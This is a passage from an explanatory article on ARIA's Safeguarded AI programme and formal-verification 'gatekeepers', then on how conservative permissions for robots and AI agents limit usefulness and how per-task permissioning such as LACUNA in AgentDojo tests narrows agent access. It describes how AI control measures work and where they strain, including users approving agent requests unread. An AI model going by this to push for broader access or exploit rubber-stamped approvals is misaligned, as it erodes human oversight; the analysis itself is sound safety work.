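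ARIA has since cancelled a phase in which a dedicated team would have developed the machine learning for the gatekeeper system. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership explained that they expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went instead to tools with which AI agents and people can write models and specifications and check proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It was still inviting applications for cybersecurity projects in September 2026 and is due to end in late 2027.

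Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications. ARIA partly agrees in its revised thesis, where it expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. Dickson's argument also supports starting with cybersecurity, because a program's code is already a formal object, unlike a power grid. But ARIA hasn't given up on physical systems, and the programme has more than a year left to show what it can verify.

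### The cost of a smaller world

A model conservative enough to keep a system safe can also make it nearly useless. To allow for people on scooters moving at 5 metres per second, the office robot would have to brake whenever anyone came within 5.5 metres, so it would hardly move in a busy corridor. Its managers could run it only at night, when the corridor is empty, but then it couldn't deliver a parcel that someone needs by noon.

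The same restriction blocks a larger share of tasks as they get longer. Suppose an office lets its agent use nine of its ten software tools, and each step of a job is equally likely to need any of the ten. The agent can finish 90% of one-step jobs, 59% of five-step jobs and 12% of twenty-step jobs. Real jobs tend to use the same few tools repeatedly, so the loss would usually be smaller, but a single missing permission can still block a day's work.

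Users may then give the agent broader access or approve its requests without reading them. Companies face a similar temptation. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks building only such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Designers can reduce the drawbacks of restriction by setting permissions for each task separately. In its AgentDojo tests, *LACUNA* gives each agent only the capabilities that its task requires. An agent that sends a schedule can read the calendar and write one email, while another agent has access to the accounts. This works well if someone can tell in advance what a task will need. If an agent needs something else halfway through, it has to stop and ask for more access, and someone has to decide whether the request is reasonable.
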